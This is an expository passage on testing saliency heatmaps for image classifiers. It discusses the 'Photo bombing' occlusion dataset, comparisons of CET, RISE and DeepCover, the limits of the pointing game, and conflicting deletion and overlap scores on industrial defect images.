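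Researchers can also test a heatmap by adding something to the image that should not matter. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) introduces a dataset called "Photo bombing", made by covering parts of the objects in ImageNet photographs and recording which pixels were covered. An explanation of the original object should avoid the covered pixels, because they no longer show the object.

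They tested CET, their own program, which ranks pixels by responsibility much as ReX does. More than 60% of its explanations did not touch the covering. RISE came second, almost 20 percentage points behind, and the comparison also included Fong and colleagues' masks and an earlier program called DeepCover. CET's explanations were the smallest, which made them less likely to touch the covering by chance. Size can't fully explain the results, though, because DeepCover's explanations were smaller than RISE's but overlapped the covering much more.

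A heatmap that overlaps the covering may still be correct. The classifier may react to the covering itself, as ResNet-50 did to the mask over the garden spider, and a correct map should then mark it. Avoiding the covering is only weak evidence that a map is correct, since a map that marked an irrelevant corner of the sky would also avoid it.

The methods ranked differently on pictures without a covering. Chockler and colleagues used a set of pictures in which a red panda counts as the correct explanation for "red panda". DeepCover found the animal in 76.7% of cases, CET in 72.3%, Fong and colleagues' method in 70.7% and RISE in 55.8%. Chockler and colleagues warn that their CET settings may fit these datasets too closely.

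### Agreement with a person's outline

The panda test assumes that the network recognises the panda from the pixels that show it. Many other tests make the same kind of assumption, including the pointing game. In this test, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box that a person has drawn around the object, and the final score is the percentage of heatmaps that score a hit. Petsiuk and colleagues report 88.9% for RISE with ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, and 90.6% for CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. On the more difficult MS COCO collection, RISE scored 55.6% and CAM scored 58.4%.

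The pointing game tests whether the map finds the object. If a network detects cows by the grass around them, a map that correctly highlights the grass would count as a miss. A program that draws boxes around cows could score hits without ever running the network. The game also uses only one point of the map, and if the object's box covers 40% of the picture, a random point has a 40% chance of a hit.

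Comparing a heatmap with a human-drawn outline of the object is more useful when someone has already shown that the network relies on the object. In that case, a map that highlights something else is probably wrong. Without that evidence, the mismatch could mean that the map is wrong or that the network uses the background, and these problems need different fixes.

Jia and colleagues found a conflict between deletion scores and overlap with the true defects in photographs of industrial products, where people had outlined the defects pixel by pixel. They measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area the two cover. Of the four networks' own maps, ViT-Tiny's matched the defects best, with an overlap of 0.244, but had the worst deletion score, 0.770. ResNet18's maps had the best deletion score, 0.413, but an overlap of only 0.133. The figures come from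 200 images and one training run per network.

ViT-Tiny may have used the defects, and the blank pixels may have kept its score high. Or it may have relied on something else in the pictures, in which case the better-looking map is the less accurate of the two. Painting a flawless surface over the defect and running the network again would help decide between these explanations.
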